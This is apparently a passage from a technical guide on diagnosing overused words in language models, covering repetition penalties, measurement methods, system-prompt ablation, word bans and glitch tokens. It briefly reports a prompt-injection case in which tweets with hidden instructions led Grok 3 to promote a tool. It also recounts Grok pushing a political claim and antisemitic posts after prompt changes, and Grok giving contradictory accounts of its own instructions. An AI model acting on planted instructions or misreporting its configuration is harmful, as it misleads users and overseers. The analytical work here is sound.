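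A popular alternative called DRY ("don't repeat yourself") penalizes a token according to the length of the earlier passage it would continue copying. To protect formatting, it restarts this measurement after certain characters, including line breaks, colons and quotation marks. Chen and Wang found that DRY can therefore miss loops of short lines or data fields. When there were six tokens between such characters, 61% of the locked texts stayed locked under DRY, compared with 0.2% when there were eight. They propose a penalty based on how many times the same continuation has already occurred. Adding it to DRY reduced loops in 1,800 structured outputs from 167 to 34, and none of those 34 ran to the length limit.

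Penalties also change text that isn't looping. DRY lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, because calculations legitimately reuse expressions. When users asked for exact repetition, the success rate fell from above 90% to about 10%. Cao and colleagues found that a stronger repetition penalty made video models' descriptions less repetitive but also less closely tied to the video.

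A repetition penalty can produce a strange word that looks like a tic. At a penalty of 1.3, Gemma 4 E4B replaced the programming command "writeln!" with "writable!", which doesn't exist in the language it was using. It also wrote "thus" instead of "that" in "I cannot help with that". The invented example earlier, where "said" became "intoned", showed the same kind of substitution. Lazaridis and colleagues saw no such damage to the code at a penalty of 1.15. If a service adds a strong penalty to stop loops and an odd word becomes common soon afterwards, the penalty is a more likely cause than a change in the weights.

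Testing the sampling settings requires turning penalties off, which can remove odd substitutes but also add loops. A change in the total is hard to interpret unless the investigator counts loops separately.

### Separating a loop from a preference for a word

Counting only the first occurrence of a word in each response removes most of a loop's effect. Incidence, the share of responses that contain the word, does this, but it also rises with response length.

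A first-occurrence rate allows for length:

first-occurrence rate = responses with the word / words written up to its first use

If a response doesn't contain the word, the denominator includes all of that response's words. Suppose a model uses "tapestry" 100 times in 1,000 responses of 500 words each, either once in each of 100 responses or 100 times in a single one. If the first use comes halfway through a response on average, the two cases compare as follows.

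| Measure | One use in each of 100 responses | 100 uses in one response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rate, per million words | 200 | 200 |
| Incidence | 10% | 0.1% |
| First-occurrence rate, per million words | 211 | 2 |

If the first-occurrence rate in comparable human writing is 5 per million, about two or three of the 1,000 responses should contain the word. Finding it in only one would be normal, but finding it in a hundred would be a huge excess. The human count must also include only the first occurrence in each text, since people also repeat a word once they have used it.

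The drawback of this method is that it ignores genuine repeated use, such as "flickered" in five different scenes of a story. An investigator can keep those uses by cutting each looping response where the loop begins and counting everything before it. This is usually better than discarding whole responses, which changes the mix of prompts in the sample because loops are more common on some prompts than others. Text from a base model needs the same treatment before any comparison of word counts.

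An investigator with access to token probabilities can also check how the word's probability changes after it has appeared. They take passages where the word would fit and measure its probability in three versions of each: one where it hasn't appeared, one where it has appeared once, and one where a whole sentence containing it has appeared several times. They then do the same with a comparison model. The following numbers are invented.

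| Earlier text | Model under suspicion | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| No use of the word | 2% | 0.1% |
| One use | 4% | 0.3% |
| Same sentence five times | 97% | 96% |

The difference in the top row points to a preference for the word, because nothing earlier in the text has made it more likely. The bottom row shows only that both models copy repeated text. If the top row had been equal and the suspected model had reached 97% in the bottom row against 40% for the other, the suspected model would be more prone to loops but have no preference for the word. A moderate rise after one use is normal in any model, since a text that mentions a tapestry once is more likely to mention it again.

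The positions of the word can help identify a loop even without probabilities. A preference can show up anywhere in a response, including the first sentence. A loop is distinguished by a cluster of uses at regular intervals, usually running to the end, with the same words around each one. A late rise alone is weaker evidence, because penalties can also push odd words into the later part of a text, and long outputs may get worse anyway. In the 16,000-token stories studied by Roush and colleagues, a language model's ratings of quality fell from about 5 out of 10 at the start to 2.5 at the end at a temperature of 1, under every truncation rule they tried.

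To check whether other words loop as readily, the investigator can also replace the suspected word in the repeated sentence with others of similar frequency and measure how quickly each version locks. Chen and Wang's results suggest that most ordinary sentences will lock once a model has repeated them enough times, so an investigator learns very little about a word from seeing it sustain a loop.

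If 50 looping responses to varied prompts get stuck on 50 different words, the model has a general problem with loops. If 45 of them get stuck on the same word, that word or the phrase around it probably helps to start the loops. The prompts need to vary because a response that lists constellations, for example, will almost always get stuck on a constellation. When Lazaridis and colleagues switched off three neurons in Gemma 4 E2B, four responses still looped, each on a different constellation, so the particular word may matter little.

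## System prompts, personas and conversation history

Text that comes before the response, such as the system prompt, earlier turns or an added document, can make a word more likely, as the text a model has just written does in a repetition loop.

### How context plants a word

A prompt affects a model's output most directly when it instructs the model to use a word or raise a topic. Willison reproduces part of a 2026 system prompt for Claude that gives the dates on which Anthropic suspended and restored access to two models, and tells Claude to confirm them if asked. The events came after Claude's training data ends, so the notice is its only source for them.

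A persona can lead a model to use a word that the prompt never mentions, as the pirate persona did with "hearties". The genre of a request can do the same without a system prompt. Example answers have a narrower effect. Developers often include two or three to show the format they want, and if each begins with "Great question", the model is likely to copy that phrase too.

The user's vocabulary may also affect a model's word choice. People adopt the words of those they talk to, but the evidence that models do this with people is mixed. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, found that two models in conversation use increasingly similar sentence structures, though this result concerns syntax, not words. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) concludes that they don't form them with each other.

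Some chat applications store notes about a user and insert them into later conversations. A user who once asked for sailing metaphors might still get "anchor" and "harbour" months later, and could easily mistake this for a tic in the model.

Retrieved documents can add stranger words to a model's output. Willison reports that in July 2025 xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, explained why Grok 4 sometimes gave its surname as "MechaHitler": it had no surname, so it searched the internet and found a viral meme about itself. Willison also describes a deliberate case from February 2025, in which Fabian Stelzer posted tweets that combined an invented word, "FriedGangliaPartyTrap", with hidden instructions. When a prompt contained that word, Grok 3 found the tweets and replied with a haiku praising an AI tool called Glif.

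The model's earlier answers are another source of repeated words. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) finds that in long conversations between models, vocabulary narrows and consecutive turns share more wording, while the meaning stays as varied or becomes more varied. A word can therefore become more common late in a conversation even when the subject doesn't require it.

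### Does telling a model to avoid a word work?

Developers who notice a tic often ban the word in the system prompt, as OpenAI did with goblins in Codex. But the ban also puts the word in the context, which could prime the model to use it.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, using 2,500 prompts that each had one expected answer, such as "The capital of France is". The model had to answer in a single word. Rana first measured P₀, the probability of the expected word without a ban, then added "Do not use the word" followed by that word and sampled 16 answers to each prompt.

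| Probability without the ban (P₀) | Prompts | Answers that used the banned word |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 43.9% |

The fitted curve is

P(banned word) = 1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

The ban fails most often for the words the model is most likely to use without it, but it also lowers the probability of those words the most. To see whether naming a word primes it, Rana compared the word's probability with and without the ban. The ban raised the probability in 27.2% of the 624 prompts where the model's greedy answer still contained the word, and in 12.8% of the other 1,876. Priming therefore occurs in this model, but only in about 410 of the 2,500 prompts, or 16%.

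Prompts where the word was already unlikely are the most relevant to word tics, since a tic such as "tapestry" usually has a low probability at any one position. Where the word's initial probability was below 0.2, the ban lowered it by an average of 0.02 in 942 prompts and raised it by an average of 0.41 in the other 62, so the overall average change was close to zero. Where the initial probability was 0.8 or above, the ban lowered it by about 0.56 on average. Banning a rare word may therefore do very little, apart from occasionally making the word much more likely.

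One-word answers are an unusual task, though, because the banned word is often the only good answer. Rana's results also come from a single model. That model paid more attention to the banned word than to "Do not" in 89.6% of failures and 92.6% of successes, which contradicts a popular explanation for failed bans. Rana suggests banning a category ("Do not mention any cities") so that the prompt never names the word, but did not test this.

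Bans look much more effective in longer answers. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two open models play Taboo in Italian with 194 cards from the board game. The player has to describe a word without using the forbidden words on the card. Google's Gemma 3 4B produced a valid description for 34.0% of cards when the prompt didn't list the forbidden words, and for 91.2% when it listed and banned them. The ban raised the rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from 24.7% to 72.2% without reasoning. With both reasoning and the ban, the model reached 97.4%.

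This comparison is more direct than most because the prompt without the ban doesn't contain the forbidden words. If priming were the main effect, adding the list would have made those words more frequent. But the forbidden words on a Taboo card are those that the answer brings to mind, so they are likely even without the ban. The result fits Rana's finding that bans work best against likely words, and it is weaker evidence about words that are rare at every position.

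The remaining violations by gpt-oss-20b with reasoning were all related forms of forbidden words. The prompt had banned these forms too, but a count of exact matches would have missed them.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, they report that telling a model "do not mention X" makes X more likely, an effect psychologists call ironic rebound. They gave nine open models this instruction, followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and measured the probability of X. But their main measure compares the probability of X soon after the ban with its probability after the ban and a long stretch of filler. Any recent mention of a word can raise its probability, so this comparison doesn't show that the model would have used X less without the ban. Several of the models, such as GPT-2 Small, also had no training in following instructions. The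 rebound was minimal or negative in gpt-oss-20b, which did well at Taboo.

An investigator can test a particular ban by comparing three prompts: one that bans the word, one that leaves it out, and one that mentions it neutrally. If the model uses the word more often with the ban than with the prompt that leaves it out, the ban is causing the extra uses. Comparing the ban with the neutral mention shows whether the increase comes from the ban's wording or from the word's presence in the prompt.

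### Grok and "white genocide"

On 14 May 2025, Grok's replies on the social network X repeatedly mentioned claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users had asked about other things. In one case reported in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), a baseball podcast asked for statistics on the player Gunnar Henderson, and Grok gave them, then began a monologue about attacks on white farmers. The News Minute's *Grok’s ‘white genocide’ responses show how generative AI can be weaponized* lists Medicaid, HBO Max and the new pope among the other topics users had asked about. South Africa's government rejects the claim of genocide (Kachwala, *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments*, Reuters, 2025).

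xAI blamed the prompt. Its statement, which 404 Media quotes, describes an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok response bot at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) says that the replies appeared to have stopped by the next day. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to monitor the bot around the clock.

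Before the fix, computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent the bot a photo from a dog show and asked, "is this true?" The reply discussed white genocide. She concluded that someone had hard-coded the response, because chatbot answers normally vary and this bot's answers made nearly identical points whatever the question.

Her inference is reasonable and fits the timing. The replies began suddenly and ended too soon for ordinary retraining to be a likely fix. A garbled token or a repetition loop would be very unlikely to produce a coherent argument about farm attacks. But xAI could have replaced one set of weights with another just as quickly, so the outside evidence doesn't establish that the prompt was the cause. Sending Golbeck's question to the same model without X's system prompt would have tested this directly. The best evidence for the prompt is xAI's account, which is plausible but doesn't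 quote the altered lines.

Grok's explanations of its behaviour are of little help in finding the cause. An AFP report on SpaceDaily quotes a reply saying it had been "instructed by my creators at xAI" to address the topic. eWeek, citing CNBC, quotes a reply denying that it was programmed to promote such ideas. Fortune (2025) reports another reply, which said it had since "been adjusted". A model generates statements about its prompt the same way it generates any other text, and a leading question can influence them. The prompt may also have changed between answers.

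A second episode that July shows the value of testing individual prompt lines. Grok had begun posting antisemitic messages and calling itself MechaHitler. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said an update had restored deprecated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. Its engineers ran "multiple ablations", experiments that remove one part at a time, and traced the behavior to three lines. In the statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, one line describes the bot as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two were instructions to reflect the tone of a user's post and to reply like a human. xAI says the lines also made Grok reinforce hateful language already in a thread, so the persona and the conversation history acted together.

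Willison had first suspected other lines in the system prompts xAI had published, but the lines xAI later blamed weren't in those prompts. Even a company's official prompt can therefore lead an investigator to suspect the wrong sentence. Willison also quotes Ian Bicking's objection that a small prompt change wouldn't push other models into such behaviour. If so, the prompt triggered the problem but Grok's training made it possible. xAI doesn't address this in its statement or give counts for its experiments.

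### Removing the prompt

An investigator can test whether the system prompt causes a tic by sending the same requests with and without it, keeping the model and settings fixed. This is usually possible through a developer interface (API) but not through a consumer app.

If the model stops overusing the word when the system prompt is removed, the prompt is necessary for the overuse under those conditions, though training may still have taught the model to answer that kind of prompt with that word. If the overuse remains, the system prompt isn't necessary for it, but the user's request may still be encouraging it. If the word becomes more common, the system prompt was probably suppressing it, perhaps by banning it.

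An API request without a system prompt may still contain hidden instructions. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* (Willison, 2025), GPT-5 correctly gave the current date through OpenAI's API, both without a system prompt and with one that Willison supplied. He infers that the service adds instructions that a developer can't replace. If a word still appears on such a service after the investigator removes the system prompt, the investigator can conclude only that it doesn't depend on the visible prompt.

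If a word is common in the consumer app but rare through the API, the app's hidden instructions are a likely cause. Stored memory, web search, different settings or a different version of the model could also explain the difference. If the word is common in both, they may share a hidden instruction.

### Deleting and paraphrasing sentences

Once removing the prompt has shown that it matters, the investigator can delete one sentence at a time and count again. Weak effects take many more responses to detect than strong ones. By the sample-size formula used for comparing model versions, detecting a fall from 40% to 20% of responses takes about 80 responses per version of the prompt, while detecting a fall from 4% to 2% takes about 1,140. Testing 20 sentences one by one for the smaller fall would require about 24,000 responses, including those for the complete prompt, and more after correcting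 for multiple tests. If only one sentence is responsible, it is quicker to delete half the prompt, see which half matters, and keep dividing.

Single deletions can miss sentences that have the same effect. In this invented example, a persona and a sample answer both invite "tapestry":

| Prompt | Responses with "tapestry" |
|---|---|
| Complete | 12% |
| Without the persona | 12% |
| Without the sample answer | 11% |
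| Without either | 2% |

If two sentences in a system prompt can each produce a word tic, deleting only one at a time leaves the tic in place and makes both sentences look irrelevant. Adding each sentence separately to an otherwise empty prompt would show that either is enough. Replacing a deleted sentence with a neutral one of similar length also helps rule out prompt length as the cause of any change.

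Paraphrasing a prompt shows whether the model is responding to the prompt's words or its meaning. For example, "You weave rich tapestries of story" could become "You write detailed stories with many connected characters". If "tapestry" then becomes rare in the output, the model was probably picking up the prompt's vocabulary. If it stays common, the persona or genre probably leads the model to use it. A single paraphrase can change the tone by accident, so it is better to test several.

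With an open model, fixed-text scoring can separate a prompt's direct effect from its indirect one. The investigator takes responses written under the prompt and scores the same text twice, once with the prompt in place and once without:

direct effect = Σ p(word | prompt, text before i) − Σ p(word | text before i)

Both sums run over every position i where the word could start. If the expected number of uses in 1,000 responses is 38 with the prompt and 9 without, the prompt is raising the word's probability directly, even with the story so far held fixed. If the second figure is 36 instead, most of the effect comes through the story, for instance because the persona led the model to set it in a castle.

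### Fresh conversations, other requests and other models

To rule out earlier turns, the investigator starts a new conversation for every request, with stored memory and web search turned off. If the model still overuses the word, conversation history can't be the cause.

Conversation history alone can make a mild preference look strong. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of using a word in an answer if the word hasn't appeared earlier in the conversation, and a 30% chance if it has. The share of answers containing the word would then rise from 2% for the first answer to 6.7% for the tenth and 10.9% for the twentieth, with no change to the weights or system prompt. A sample of long chats would therefore overstate how often the model uses the word when it hasn't already appeared.

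Testing the model in different genres shows how widely the habit extends. If a word is common in its stories but absent from its emails, the genre may explain it, so the next step is to compare the model's stories with human stories. If the model overuses the word in stories, emails and technical answers alike, genre is a poor explanation, but an instruction like Grok's could still cause the overuse.

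Testing a model in several languages can show whether it overuses a word or an idea. If it overuses "tapestry" in English and the equivalent words in French and Japanese, it may favour the image, or the system prompt may contain an instruction to use it. If the excess appears only in English, the habit is probably specific to the English word. Each language needs its own human baseline, because a literal translation may be much rarer or more common than the original.

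Giving the prompt to an unrelated model tests whether the suspected model reacts to it unusually. Both models also need a run without the prompt. The figures below are invented.

| Model | No system prompt | Storyteller prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected model | 1% | 20% |
| Unrelated model, if the prompt invites the word generally | 1% | 18% |
| Unrelated model, if the suspected model reacts unusually | 1% | 2% |

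If the unrelated model reaches 18%, the suspected model's training needs no special explanation. A single unrelated model is weak evidence, because models from different companies may have trained on similar text, including each other's answers. Several models from different developers would be a better test.

If the unrelated model reaches only 2%, the suspected model probably has a learned preference that the prompt activates. Training could produce this by rewarding a word under one persona, as may have happened with OpenAI's Nerdy persona in the goblin case. An investigator who ran only the removal test would wrongly attribute the word to the prompt alone, because the word almost vanishes without the prompt. The unrelated model could also stay at 2% because it was trained less on instructions or is worse at following them, so the investigator should check that it adopts the storyteller's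 style at all.

Sun and colleagues used classifiers to show that most models keep much of their characteristic vocabulary when the prompt changes slightly, so a word that persists across all these variations is a good candidate for a learned preference. In a consumer app, however, a word that persists through every available test may still come from the hidden prompt.

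## Tokenizer effects and under-trained tokens

The tokenizer can also affect word counts, regardless of the prompt and decoding settings. Its vocabulary usually includes some *under-trained tokens*, which the model rarely or never saw in training. These "glitch tokens" have caused some strange answers, but they are a poor explanation for most word tics.

### How merging builds a vocabulary

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. A program starts with single bytes or characters and finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text. It adds the merged pair to the vocabulary as a new token, then repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, often between 32,000 and 262,000 tokens. To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order.

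Suppose the sample contains "cat" 50 times, "mat" 30 times and "cart" 20 times. The most frequent pair is "a" and "t", with 80 occurrences, so the first new token is "at". The next merges produce "cat" (50 occurrences) and "mat" (30). The token "at" stays in the vocabulary, although the tokenizer no longer produces it for any word in the sample.

Real vocabularies contain many such leftovers. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) gives the example of "TheNitrome" in the GPT-2 tokenizer, a fragment of the longer token "TheNitromeFan". The tokenizer uses the longer token wherever the full name appears, so the shorter token rarely appears in the model's training data.

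A token can also be common in the tokenizer's data but rare in the model's, because developers usually build the tokenizer separately, from a smaller sample. A single repetitive file in that sample can create a token. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens in StarCoder2, a model for programming code, to one document that illustrated the maximum length of a Java variable name by repeating a misspelled "Lorem ipsum".

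Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026), in *From Where Words Come*, counted how many code repositories contained each merge in a tokenizer they built. The first 5,000 merges included "PHPFHIR" and its fragments, which came from a single project. When they skipped merges that occurred in fewer than 20 repositories, a Java tokenizer used 6% more of its vocabulary on new files and compressed the text slightly better. *MUTANT* (2025) filled the last 10% of the vocabulary with multi-word expressions instead of more word pieces, which also left fewer tokens that looked under-trained.

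A mismatch between the tokenizer's training data and the model's can greatly increase the number of under-trained tokens. GPT-NeoX 20B and its tokenizer were both trained on The Pile, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 under-trained tokens in the model. They confirmed 178 in OLMo v1.7 7B, which uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different data.

### The discovery of "SolidGoldMagikarp"

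*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) credits Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins with the first systematic account of glitch tokens, in 2023. They examined *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model, and found a group of tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-3 whose embeddings were close to the average embedding. The models couldn't repeat these tokens correctly.

The most famous glitch token is "SolidGoldMagikarp" with a leading space. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's text-davinci-003 answered "Distribute" when asked to repeat it. Land and Bartolo later confirmed that the token is under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2, which both use the GPT-2 tokenizer, but not in GPT-2 itself. Whether a token is under-trained therefore depends on the model's training as well as the tokenizer.

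### Finding under-trained tokens

The first of the three steps in Land and Bartolo's method examines only the tokenizer. It converts each token to text and tokenizes that text again. If the result is a different token or sequence, ordinary text can never produce the original token, so it is set aside as unreachable. This step also sets aside tokens that contain only part of a character, because they can't be written in a prompt as readable text.

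The second step ranks the remaining tokens by their embeddings. A model has an input embedding for each token it reads and an output embedding e(t) that it uses to score the token as a possible next one. The score is

s(t) = e(t) · h

where h is a list of numbers that the model computes from the text so far, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. At every training step, the model raises the score of the correct next token and lowers the others. A token that never occurs only ever gets lowered, so the output embeddings of untrained tokens drift in a shared direction. Land and Bartolo take the average u of some tokens known to be unused, such as reserved placeholders, and measure each token's cosine distance from it:

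distance(t) = 1 − e(t) · u / (|e(t)| |u|)

A distance near 0 suggests an under-trained token.

Many models keep separate input embeddings, which offer a simpler indicator. If a token never appears in the input, training changes its input embedding only through *weight decay*, which steadily shrinks a model's weights. The embedding therefore ends up close to zero or stays at its small starting value, depending on how the developers applied weight decay. The first version of OLMo had none, so Land and Bartolo had to use its output embeddings instead. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* relies partly on the size of embeddings, and a reader commented on the post that, for similar reasons, size alone isn't conclusive.

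The third step tests the 2% of tokens that look most suspicious, using three prompts that try to get the model to write each one. One prompt describes a device that repeats its input exactly and shows the token going in and coming out many times. Another asks what the token means, in a format where the answer begins by quoting it. The last repeats the token several times for the model to continue. Land and Bartolo confirm a token as under-trained if its probability stays below 1% on all three.

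This step usually confirmed between 5% and 50% of the candidates, or 0.1% to 1% of the whole vocabulary. To check the 2% cut-off, Land and Bartolo also tested every eligible token in OLMo v1.7. They confirmed 191 tokens, 175 of which the shorter search had found. OLMo's training data is public, so they could show that the embedding measures closely follow how often each token occurs in that data.

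The test for closed models was to reformat a list of supposed passwords without changing a character. Every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o failed on many of the strings that were under-trained in open models with the same tokenizer.

### Current vocabularies and looser tests

Later studies report far more glitch tokens, mainly because they use looser tests. *GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gave Llama 2 one attempt to repeat each token and counted any inexact copy as a failure. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models, including recent ones such as Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, could repeat each token, spell it and count its characters.

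| Model | Test | Tokens that fail | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Probability below 1% on every prompt (Land and Bartolo) | 20 | 0.06% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Inexact copy on one prompt (Zhang and colleagues) | 6,425 | 20% |
| Llama 3 8B | Probability below 1% on every prompt (Land and Bartolo) | 556 | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Inexact copy (Tang and colleagues) | 11,733 | 9.1% |
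| Llama 3.1 8B | Any of three tasks (Tang and colleagues) | 22,026 | 17.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Inexact copy (Tang and colleagues) | 16,884 | 6.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Any of three tasks (Tang and colleagues) | 29,451 | 11.9% |

The two figures for Llama 2 differ by a factor of about 320. If a model gives the requested token a probability of 40% and another token 50%, greedy decoding produces the wrong one, so the requested token fails Zhang's test but easily passes Land and Bartolo's. Spelling and counting are also harder than copying, because the model processes each token as a unit, not as separate letters. Under-trained tokens clearly still exist in current vocabularies, but Tang's totals don't show how many there are.

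Model size also affects how many tokens fail. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B share a tokenizer, but 22,026 tokens fail at least one task in the 8B model, compared with 15,878 in the 70B model.

Some behavior blamed on glitch tokens probably has another cause. Tang and colleagues cite *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026) as a sign that glitch tokens still affect Claude Opus 5. But the prompt in that post contained only the words "see the below" and a dash. Hruss thinks Claude wrote the missing text itself, as a base model would. That seems more plausible than a glitch token, since every word in the prompt is common in training data.

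### Types of glitch token and what they do

Li and colleagues tested seven models with three tokenizers, which have 182,517 tokens between them. Their tasks were also repeating, spelling and counting, and a token counted as a glitch token if a model failed any one of them. They found 7,895 and sorted them by form:

- word tokens, which run common words together, such as "ByPrimaryKey"
- letter tokens, which form no recognizable word, such as "davidjl"
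- character tokens, which contain no letters
- letter-character tokens, which mix letters with other symbols
- special tokens, which contain characters outside the basic English set, such as "réalis".

They also sorted the failures into five kinds: misspelling the token, claiming to be unable to do the task, giving an unrelated answer, repeating the question and producing random characters. In the repetition task, random characters were the most common failure for all seven models. They made up from 30% of failures in Llama 2 7B to 80% in GPT-3.5. Without a length limit, answers to prompts with glitch tokens averaged 199 tokens, against 59 for normal ones, a difference large enough to raise the incidence of many ordinary words.

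The 7,895 glitch tokens are a mixed group. They include "hierarchy", which GPT-3.5 misspelled by adding letters, although the word is common and must have appeared often in the training data. Glitch tokens made up an average of 2.1% to 3.4% of the text in three collections of chatbot conversations and instructions. Tokens that are rare in training couldn't account for so much ordinary text, so many of these must be well-trained tokens that the models had trouble spelling or counting.

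Models that share a tokenizer also fail on different tokens. Llama 2 7B and 13B had 1,070 glitch tokens in common, an overlap of only 34%. The overlap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was 65%.

### A failure to read and a habit of writing

Under-trained tokens mostly cause problems when they appear in a prompt, whereas a word tic is a fluent word that the model writes even when the prompt doesn't contain it. A word can become a tic only if the model gives it a high probability in many contexts, but training lowers the score of an under-trained token in almost every context.

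A model can almost never produce a token that it wasn't trained to predict. The start-of-text marker in AI21's Jamba model clearly appeared in training, but presumably only as the first token, so the model never had to predict it. In Land and Bartolo's tests, its probability never rose above about one in 100 million, even though the prompts made it the obvious next token. At that probability, 1,000 responses of 500 tokens each would together contain it 0.005 times on average.

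*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* similarly contrasts glitch tokens, which come from too few examples in the training text, with groups of words whose strong mark on a model's weights suggests too many examples.

The simplest check is to ask the model to repeat the suspected word. If it copies "tapestry" or "delve" without difficulty, as any current model surely will, the word isn't under-trained in Land and Bartolo's sense. Word tics are also unlikely to be under-trained tokens because the two tend to be different kinds of token. Chizhov and colleagues examined the 2% of tokens in Qwen2.5 Coder whose embeddings looked most under-trained. About 93% were words or characters in non-Latin scripts, and only 2.2% were Latin-script words other than variable names and words in capitals. The stray "极" in DeepSeek V3.1 is a common Chinese character, so under-training is an unlikely cause there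 too.

An under-trained token in the prompt can still lead a model to produce fluent but irrelevant words. When Li and colleagues asked text-davinci-003 about "TheNitrome", it answered about curry, but it correctly described the game studio when a space split the name into ordinary tokens. In a similar example from Tang and colleagues, a model described an icon library when given "fort awesome" but a fort-building game when given "fortawesome". If a company's system prompt contained such a name, an unrelated word could appear in many responses and look like a tic.

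An investigator can test for this by respelling the name in the prompt and counting again. With an open model, it is better to keep the text the same and replace only the token with others that spell the same string. Tang and colleagues did this for every token that failed their tests, choosing the best replacement for each from several candidates. On average, 85% of the failing tokens then passed all three tasks, with no change to the weights. This is strong evidence that the original token caused the failure in those cases. Splitting each token in a single fixed way worked for only 38% to 44%, so one unsuccessful replacement doesn't rule out the token as the cause.

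### Split words, spaces and incomplete characters

Other tokenizer effects are less dramatic but more likely to distort a measurement of an ordinary word.

If a tokenizer splits a word, other words may share its first token. Suppose "Elara" is "El" plus "ara", and "Elias" is "El" plus "ias". If "El" has a probability of 30% and "ara" follows it 40% of the time, the probability of "Elara" is 12%. An investigator who read only the first token's probability would get 30%, which also includes "Elias", "Eleanor" and every other name that starts with that token.

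Most tokenizers attach a space to the start of the word after it, so "tapestry" in mid-sentence is a different token from "tapestry" straight after a quotation mark or at the start of a line. Capitalization creates more variants. The model scores each variant separately, so searching the token record for one will miss the others. Frequency penalties also usually count each variant separately, so a word that alternates between two variants gets a smaller penalty than one that always appears as the same token.

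Because the space comes at the start of a word, the word's last token doesn't show that the word has ended. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) gives the example of "mat" following "I was a". The token for "mat" is also the first token of "matron", which is much more likely there. If the token has a probability of 2% and "ron" follows it 90% of the time, the word "mat" has a probability of 0.2%.

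The end of the prompt can also distort word scores. If an investigator scores possible next words after "The city is a rich" and leaves a space at the end, many tokenizers turn that space into a separate token. The model then has to continue with "tapestry" without a space attached, which rarely happens in its training text, so the word may look far less likely than it is. The same can happen if the prompt stops inside a word, such as at "tapes". If the tokenizer always encoded "tapestry" as one token in the training text, the model never learned to follow "tapes" with "try". It is safest to end the prompt after a complete word and start the text to be scored with the space.

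Some tokens contain only part of a character. In UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, a plain English letter takes one byte, "é" takes two, and many Chinese characters take three. If a model writes the first byte of "é" and then a token that doesn't complete it, the software usually shows a replacement symbol, often a question mark in a black diamond. The same symbol can appear if a response reaches its length limit in the middle of a character, or if the software converts each token to text separately instead of joining their bytes first. Converting all the recorded tokens together will remove the symbol if separate conversion caused it. If the symbol remains, the bytes are incomplete because the model didn't finish the character, the response reached its length limit, or there was a serving fault.

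### Adding up a word's probability

The same text can often come from several token sequences. As *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024) points out, a tokenizer assigns each word one sequence even if others would decode to the same word. The model can produce any of them. The full probability of a word w is therefore a sum over every sequence of tokens t₁ to tₖ that spells it:

P(w | context) = Σ p(t₁ … tₖ | context) × p(word ends | context, t₁ … tₖ)

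The first factor is the product of the token probabilities, each given the tokens before it. The second is the total probability of all next tokens that would end the word, such as those starting with a space or a full stop, or the end-of-response marker.

This invented example uses the word "delve" with a space in front. After each sequence, the word ends with probability 0.8 and otherwise continues, usually as "delved" or "delves".

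| Token sequence | Product of token probabilities | Word ends | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "delve" | 0.010 | 0.8 | 0.00800 |
| "del" + "ve" | 0.004 × 0.25 = 0.001 | 0.8 | 0.00080 |
| "d" + "elve" | 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.00008 |
| Total | | | 0.00888 |

The probability of "delve" is about 0.89%. The single token's probability of 1% is too high because it includes "delved" and "delves", while the first row's contribution of 0.8% is too low because it leaves out the other spellings. If the investigator counts all forms of the verb together, the second factor should also include the continuations that produce them.

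A string of n characters can be split into tokens in up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, so "delve" with its leading space has up to 32 possible splits. In practice, a few splits usually have nearly all the probability, because the model's training text mostly contained the split the tokenizer produces. Searching the finished text of sampled responses for the word avoids the problem, since it counts the word however it was split.

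If a model wrote "del" and then "ve", and the investigator saves only the text, the tokenizer will probably encode it as the single token "delve" when the investigator later scores the response. The probabilities will then be for a token sequence that the model didn't write. Saving the token IDs along with the text prevents this.

### Why a shared tokenizer rules out one explanation

A base model and its post-trained version normally use the same tokenizer. OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, for example, states that the company used one tokenizer with 201,088 tokens across all training stages. If two such models assign "delve" different probabilities after the same tokens, the tokenizer can't be the sole cause. The difference must come from the weights, provided the software computes both sets of probabilities correctly.

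The tokenizer may still have contributed. For instance, post-training might promote a word with its own token more easily than one that takes three tokens. Post-training could also shift probability from one spelling of a word to another without making the word itself more likely, so the comparison should sum the word's probability over its spellings.

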